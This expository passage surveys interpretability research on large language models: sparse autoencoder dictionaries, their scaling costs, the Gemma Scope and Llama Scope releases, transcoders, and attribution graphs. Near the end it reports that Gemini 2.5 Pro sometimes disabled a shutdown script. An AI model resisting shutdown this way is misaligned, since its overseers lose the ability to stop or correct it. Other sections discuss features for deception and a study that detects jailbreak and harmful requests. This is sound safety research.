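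Bricken and colleagues already worried that training an autoencoder could become more expensive than training the model itself. For an MLP with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 times as many features would have a million. Each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, so the autoencoder would have 20 billion parameters for one layer. It might also have to see a large part of the model's training text to find rare features.

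### Scaling laws for dictionaries

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. A team with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. Anthropic's researchers first studied this choice on a four-layer transformer and reported the results in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. They trained autoencoders with many combinations of feature count and training steps, and recorded which gave the lowest loss for each compute budget.

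Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for their largest dictionary, and a similar trend to choose its learning rate, so they did not have to experiment at full scale.

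These laws show how to lower the loss efficiently, but the researchers wanted features that people can understand, and a lower loss does not guarantee that. The loss also depends on the sparsity weight $\lambda$. In the April experiments, a dictionary of 131,072 features on the four-layer model used about 82 features per token and left 10% of the variance unexplained at $\lambda = 2$, compared with 9 features and 25% at $\lambda = 10$. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that this was the best choice.

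### Three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

The team chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so an autoencoder for it takes less compute. The residual stream also contains the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model has spread a feature over several of them. The team chose the middle layer because they expected the most abstract features to be there, away from both the input and the output.

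| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counts as dead if it is never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so most of the added features are dead by this test. Some of them may just be rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead too. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

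On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, a typical error vector is up to $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times as long as the activation's deviation from the average activation.

The features were much richer than those from the one-layer model. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoders on text alone. Few of the features simply duplicated a neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each explanation to predict new activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

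### The Golden Gate Bridge and other steering tests

The best-known feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, from the largest dictionary. The team had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature on how well they fitted this description. The strongest activations nearly all came from mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones came from other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. To check whether the feature missed mentions of the bridge, the team tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this feature was the most active in every language.

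They then tested whether the feature affects what the model writes by holding it at ten times its highest normal value during a conversation. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate, because the researchers had chosen the label only from texts that activate the feature. But the model never reaches such a value on its own, so the test shows little about how much the feature matters in ordinary use. An experiment in the April updates addresses this more directly. In the four-layer model, doubling a feature's normal strength or removing the feature raised the loss more than chance would predict, though the researchers called this result preliminary.

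Other steering tests produced more specific changes. One feature responds to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, in at least three programming languages. When the team forced it on, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected program. Another feature responds to functions that add. Forcing it on made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answer 3.

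The researchers also found features for deception, flattery and the production of biological weapons. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before this answer. When they strengthened this feature, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget things. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into such features, since a model needs some representation of lying even to understand a story about a liar. They did not show that any of the features was useful for safety.

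### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary. A complete dictionary would probably have a feature for every borough, so this one was missing about 13.

To search for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase that names it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions matched the concept. Because the researchers know independently what the model can say about London, they have a list of concepts that the dictionary should contain, which explained variance does not provide.

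The reconstruction may still contain information that has no feature of its own. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, and the model might identify a borough in a similar way. A researcher looking for a single borough feature would then not find one, and would have to guess the combination.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it comes up. The team tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In all four groups, common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature if it occurred slightly less than once per $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion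 live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

### What a complete dictionary would cost

Chris Olah made a similar argument in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He compared the undiscovered features to dark matter because they might be the vast majority of all features, yet too rare for any dictionary ever to pick out.

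Olah's estimate assumes the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. The model could instead combine more general features, as in the New York example, so the true number of features may be lower. Olah also pointed out that rare features matter less on average, because the model seldom uses them. This is only partly reassuring for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may also be rare. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" differently in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, to mean the variance in activations that a dictionary fails to explain. They found that a linear formula could predict about half of this error from the activation, so it is not all noise.

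If a model's vectors were 10,000 numbers long, each feature would need 20,000 weights, and a dictionary of a billion features would need 20 trillion. That is twice the rumoured size of the largest models of 2026, and the dictionary would cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may need a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it. If so, the training data would grow in proportion to the number of features, and a dictionary 100 times as large would take 100 times as many tokens and 10,000 times as much computing.

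The team did not calculate a total, but they thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the middle layer contained. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms. One idea was to build the autoencoder as a mixture of experts, so that each activation would pass through only a small part of the dictionary.

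Researchers could explain nearly the whole addition network only because it was so small. With a dictionary, a model's size no longer prevents an analysis, because a team can limit the number of features to what its budget allows. But the list of features is less complete for a larger model.

### OpenAI's TopK dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. They used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model and 40 billion training tokens.

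They changed how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. The usual penalty has the side effect of making the active features too weak. Suppose that a single feature has a true strength of $a$ and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of $f$. The loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature with a true strength of 2 comes out at 1.75. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their own dictionaries.

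The OpenAI team's method, TopK, has no penalty. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b))$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts from the activation and the decoder adds back. Training then minimises only the squared error of the reconstruction. If $k$ is 32, exactly 32 features are active on every token, so the researchers can choose the sparsity directly instead of trying different values of $\lambda$. However, a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues considered probably not ideal.

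OpenAI's researchers also kept most features alive. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% died. They started training with each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which had 34 million features in total.

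### What the GPT-4 scaling laws predict

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a fully trained dictionary leaves unexplained, given its number of features $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the unexplained share. With 128 active features, the formula gives an unexplained share of 28% for a million features and 23% for 16 million, with a floor of 18%. Enlarging the dictionary further would therefore still leave most of that 23% unexplained.

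The researchers had not expected a floor. They suggested that activations may contain noise, which has no pattern to learn, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. The second possibility would be worse for the method, because the model might use that structure. They extrapolated the floor from the dictionaries they trained, so a different type of autoencoder might get below it.

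Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries need more training data, but less than in proportion to their size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to fully train a dictionary with $n$ features grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. A dictionary 100 times as large would therefore need about 20 times as many tokens and 2,000 times as much computing, rather than the 10,000 times implied by Templeton and colleagues' assumption of proportional growth. They noted that this trend must eventually break, since each feature would otherwise have almost no examples to learn from.

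In a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4, the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error when $k$ was fixed, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly for them. A dictionary of fixed size will therefore explain less of each model as the models grow.

### GPT-4 at a tenth of its training compute

To measure the effect of what the dictionary misses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the dictionary's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a model would have a little under a third as many parameters, or about 570 billion if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion.

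On the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The two figures differ so much because this measure compares the dictionary with setting all activations to zero, which destroys the residual stream and makes almost any reconstruction look good. If zeroing raised the loss by 10, recovering 98.2% would still leave an increase of 0.18. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code test differ by only 0.08. The texts differ, but the comparison shows that a small difference in loss can separate one generation of models from the next.

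The dictionary is meant to list what GPT-4 represents, and any explanation based on its features can cover only the information they carry. Researchers who describe these features are in effect describing the weaker model that results when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces GPT-4's own activations. GPT-4's advantage over that model depends on the reconstruction error, which the dictionary does not divide into labeled features. Researchers could read every active feature while GPT-4 solved a hard problem and still miss the information it needed to solve it.

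Even the 10% overstates how much people understand, because the reconstruction uses every feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Gao and colleagues reported that many random activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single meaning. Explanations can also score better than they should. In one example from earlier research, a neuron responded to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" scored highly because it covered every case where the neuron responded, even though it also covered many where it didn't. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced the features' activations with those predicted from simple automatic explanations. This worked better than a model based on pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline for a language model.

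The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities suffered most. The researchers also used passages of only 64 tokens, about 50 words, and conceded that these may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The loss of performance could be greater on longer passages.

### Why neither model has an exact place on the chart

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so a chart of model size can only show these two models as ranges. Templeton and colleagues gave safety and competition as reasons for withholding Sonnet's size and for leaving the units off some of their graphs.

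If GPT-4 has the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest known frontier model in June 2024 and its size ratio is 1. The ratio for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, is harder to estimate because Erdil's figure of 400 billion parameters is for its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude 3 Sonnet had between 100 and 400 billion parameters, its ratio was between 4.5 and 18. Even 18 is less than the ratio of 26 for Chinchilla a year earlier.

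OpenAI's dictionary came out about 15 months after GPT-4, compared with 78 days for Anthropic's dictionary and Claude 3 Sonnet. Judged only by model size and release lag, mechanistic interpretability had nearly caught up with the frontier by mid-2024. Both analyses are a grade below the GPT-2 circuit in depth, because they only list features at a single layer.

### Representations without the computation

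A dictionary can still show parts of a computation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, requires several steps: Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. The team removed the active features one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the score of "Sacramento" compared with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

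These features were hard to find by looking for the most active ones, since the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. The researchers could find them faster with attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature, without a separate run for each one. When they asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. One would expect this if the model uses those last two features as steps towards the capital, and not just because they are related to Bryant.

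The experiment shows that the right intermediate concepts are present and affect the answer, but not how the model gets from the Lakers to California, because the weights that make this connection are in layers the dictionary does not cover. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features only reflected the words of the input or the upcoming output, probably because most of the computation happened before or after the middle layer.

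More dictionaries would help, and early results from other layers revealed steps of other computations. But Templeton and colleagues also expected problems that a dictionary for the residual stream cannot solve. If the model builds up a feature over many layers, a dictionary for the middle layer captures it only half-formed. Attention heads may also have features in superposition, spread over several heads. Gao and colleagues left the search for circuits in GPT-4 to future work.

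## Open feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Outside researchers could do little with the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because they had no access to the models' activations. In July 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The largest Gemma 2 model with dictionaries for every layer has 9 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of the rumoured size of GPT-4.

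### What Gemma Scope covers

Gemma 2 comes in versions with 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at three places in every layer of the two smaller versions: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the layer. The smallest version has 26 layers and the middle one has 42, for a total of 204 places, each with at least two dictionaries of different widths. For the 27-billion-parameter version, they trained dictionaries only on the residual stream, at three of its 46 layers.

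The collection has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Anthropic's largest dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about as many. In most places in the 9-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two dictionaries has 131,072 features. If the frequency rule found for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, these dictionaries will mostly lack features for anything that comes up less than once in 130,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

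### A separate threshold for each feature

The Gemma Scope dictionaries use a method called JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. If the encoder's score $z_i$ is above the threshold, the feature keeps that score as its strength. Otherwise its strength is zero:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. It doesn't depend on their strengths, so it avoids shrinkage. For a single feature with true strength $a$ and estimated strength $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda$ if the feature is active, which is lowest at $f = a$. If the feature is off, the loss is $a^2$. Activating the feature therefore lowers the loss only if $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a feature of strength 2 stays at 2, and one of strength 0.4 is switched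 off.

Unlike TopK, the method lets a complicated token have more active features than a simple one. But slightly changing a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active features, so the ordinary gradient doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The team used an approximate gradient instead.

### Storage and computing

Lieberum and colleagues computed Gemma's activations once, saved them to disk and trained many dictionaries on them. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

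Training the Gemma Scope dictionaries took roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024), this was about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the computing needed to generate the larger model's outputs that Gemma learned from. Few university groups could afford that much computing, which was a reason to publish the results.

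### Llama Scope

One academic group built a comparable set. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They trained two dictionaries at each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 131,000. They used TopK, which fixes the number of active features, and after training replaced that fixed number with a threshold, so that about 50 features are active on average.

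The larger dictionaries did more than split the smaller ones' features into finer ones. In the middle layer, the large dictionary had a feature that responds only to Brexit, while the closest match in the small one responds to historical movements in general. The researchers could not interpret about 10% of the features they inspected by hand. This figure probably understates the problem, because they judged features only by the texts that activate them most strongly.

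Replacing the middle layer's activations with the larger dictionary's reconstruction raised Llama's loss by 0.162, about twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code test, although the texts and tokenizers are different. Replacing every layer's activations at once would presumably raise the loss more.

Dictionaries worked best on different parts of the model in the two projects. The residual stream gave He and colleagues their best results, but in Gemma, reconstructing it raised the loss more than reconstructing the output of the attention heads or the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues explained that a layer adds only a small amount to the stream, so even a large error in its output does little harm. They also noted that researchers had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

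### Gemma Scope 2 and its transcoders

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended full coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and four layers of each model have residual-stream dictionaries with up to a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) released the set in December 2025, after storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion dictionary parameters.

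The new release also has transcoders for every layer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features describe what the MLP does. With $x$ as the MLP's input and $f$ as the feature strengths computed from it, the prediction is

$$y' = W_d f + b_d + W_s x$$

The last term is a shortcut that computes the linear part of the MLP's output, so the features only need to account for the rest. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is also linear, which makes computations much easier to trace through several layers. The first Gemma Scope had transcoders only for the smallest model, while Llama Scope had them at every layer.

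Some features are spread over several layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer may capture only fragments of them. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this by letting a feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it needs a separate set of decoder weights for every such pair of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 351 pairs, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 1,953 pairs. The larger model's vectors are also nearly five times as long, so its transcoder would need about 26 times as many decoder weights for the same number of features per layer. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

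### How the cost of covering every layer grows

Even separate dictionaries for each layer take a lot of computing resources in large models. Suppose a model has $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$, and researchers train dictionaries at three places per layer, with $32d$ features in each dictionary. Each dictionary has an encoder and a decoder with $32d^2$ weights each, so the full set has $192Ld^2$ weights. The layers of a standard transformer have about $12Ld^2$ parameters, so the dictionaries would be about 16 times as large as the model.

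The table shows this calculation for four models. The storage column is based on 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number, as in the first Gemma Scope, and on the assumption that the vectors at all three places are the same length.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Vector length | Stored activations | Dictionary parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 6 petabytes | 26 billion |
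| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 14 petabytes | 104 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | 32 petabytes | 344 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 113 petabytes | 2.8 trillion |

Storage grows more slowly than the model, but the dictionaries grow at least as fast as the model does. If training the dictionaries always took 15% of the compute used to train the model, a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would need $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ for its dictionaries, which is about 50 times what GPT-3's training took but within a large developer's budget.

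These dictionaries would be coarse, though. At 32 features per dimension, each dictionary for GPT-3 would have about 393,000 features, far fewer than the 34 million in Anthropic's largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which still had no features for many London boroughs. Dictionaries with 34 million features at all 126 places in Gemma 2 9B would have about 30 trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as the model itself. Researchers with a limited budget therefore have to choose between many features in one layer and fewer in every layer.

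Wide coverage has also meant a larger ratio of frontier model size to studied model size. The ratio was about 200 for Gemma 2 9B in July 2024 and about 225 for Llama 3.1 8B that October, if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. It was about 110 for Gemma 3 27B in December 2025, based on the 3 trillion parameters that Musk gave for Grok 4.

### A test on harmful requests

By early 2025, DeepMind's team had spent more than a year on dictionaries without knowing how good they were, since nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with. The team then tested dictionaries on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the dictionaries did worse than a much simpler method.

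That method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The alternative probe used only one or a few dictionary features. The team expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because an ordinary probe can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, while a few meaningful features should capture only harmfulness.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the request in capital letters.

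The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single feature separated even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features did, but they scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

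One reason is that the dictionaries lose some of Gemma's information about harmful intent. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction, with every feature available, scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned features and how much from the concept itself, which may not be a simple combination of a few other concepts.

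The features did help the team find an accidental difference between the two groups. One of the features that best separated the groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

The test was hard for dictionaries to win because the linear probe was nearly perfect, so features could at best have tied with it. The researchers also had thousands of labelled examples of what they wanted to find, whereas dictionaries should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. But features also rarely won when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The team could also use simpler methods to find flaws in datasets. The two studies share some researchers, so they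 are not fully independent. Anthropic, however, had found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a good reconstruction is still weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features a model uses.

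### Why DeepMind's team changed its strategy

After the harmful-request results, the team gave dictionary research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems.

The team gave several reasons. Dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When a component is removed, other parts of the model compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so interventions rarely give clear results. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which most existing methods handle badly. And the team had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how much a given reduction helped.

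The team now wants to judge every project by a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for one expected in future models. It also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if these don't look inside the model. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

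This approach affects the size of the models researchers study. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy networks and GPT-2 small off its list of generally useful subjects because they differ so much from frontier models that a finding may be only a quirk of those models. It holds projects on them to a higher standard. The announcement still describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

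Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks later. The team still considered dictionaries useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and McDougall and colleagues presented the release as a tool for tracing circuits and debugging models. They were less interested in designing better autoencoders.

### The replies

Some critics thought the new strategy would discourage important discoveries. One commenter on the announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories and consider only plans that would pay off within ten years. The team concedes that curiosity-driven research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, but argues that such work already attracts more than its share of researchers.

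A 2026 post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how the team measures success. It argues that if studies of a model's internals must beat simple methods on practical tasks, researchers will end up continuing only the work that scores well, even if it explains little. In the harmful-request test, for example, the linear probe won easily but doesn't show how Gemma recognises a harmful request.

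Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer many wrong assumptions at once, and partial methods to adding print statements and guessing. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning.

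Gao argues that ambitious research does have good feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with those their explanations predict and measure how much performance falls. By the strictest such measures, he writes, every existing method scores zero, which leaves plenty of room to show progress. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He thinks researchers would learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

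One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Completely answering even one question would require checking that no other part of the network changes the answer. If Gao would accept answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one.

The practical disagreement is largely about whether findings from small models apply to large ones. Gao hopes that understanding small models thoroughly will reveal recurring patterns that make larger ones easier to analyse, while DeepMind's team expects many findings not to transfer. There is little evidence so far. Curve detectors recur across image classifiers, but GPT-2 medium only partly resembled GPT-2 small.

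*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, proposes using another AI system to do most of the work of understanding a model. Researchers would train this assistant to predict the model's behaviour from its activations. In the version already built, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers people's questions using only this list. The assistant can improve with more data and computing power, so a larger model would not necessarily require more human work. People would have to rely on the assistant's answers, which they could check only to a limited extent using the list of concepts.

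## Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.6: from tracing computation to reading activations

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace steps that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had left unexplained, such as the one from the Lakers to California. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on a small 18-layer transformer (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

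Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size. It was the company's lightweight model, so it was probably smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil estimated at about 400 billion parameters. If so, Grok 3, with 3 trillion parameters, was more than seven times as large as Haiku.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

The method produces attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, like those later released for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths there are

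$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output at that layer is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

The prediction for layer 3, for example, is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. This makes the graphs much simpler. If a model strengthens the same concept in ten consecutive layers, separate transcoders may need a chain of ten features to represent it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one.

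Training minimises the squared error of the predictions over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For a feature with strength $a$ and decoder weights of overall length $w$, the penalty is $\lambda \tanh(c\,w\,a)$, where the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small, but levels off at 1. Its value is about 0.10 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3. A very strong feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty works much like the count of active features in Gemma Scope.

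The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. A transcoder with that many features for Llama 3.1 8B, spread evenly over the model's 32 layers, would have about 2.2 trillion weights, some 270 times as many as the model. Each feature would need one encoder vector and an average of 16.5 decoder vectors, and each vector would be 4,096 numbers long.

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement was probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easily predicted tokens. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku.

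### The graph for one prompt

A replacement that often disagrees with the original is a shaky basis for explaining it, and errors in early layers can compound in later ones. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its vectors.
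2. They add the transcoder's error at each layer back to its prediction.
3. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.

The corrected version is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match does not show that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

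The graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. Each edge's value is the strength of its source node multiplied by a connection weight. These effects are linear when attention and rescaling are held fixed, so the edges leading into a feature add up to its score before the threshold.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 1. It receives 1.5 from a feature for Texas, 0.8 from a feature for saying a capital, and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.1, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 0.6 and the "Austin" feature would be inactive. The total includes the error node's contribution, which nobody can interpret.

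Only about a hundred features are active on each token, but a short prompt can still produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

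### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital. Together with the Texas features, these promote "Austin". The other route goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

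The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

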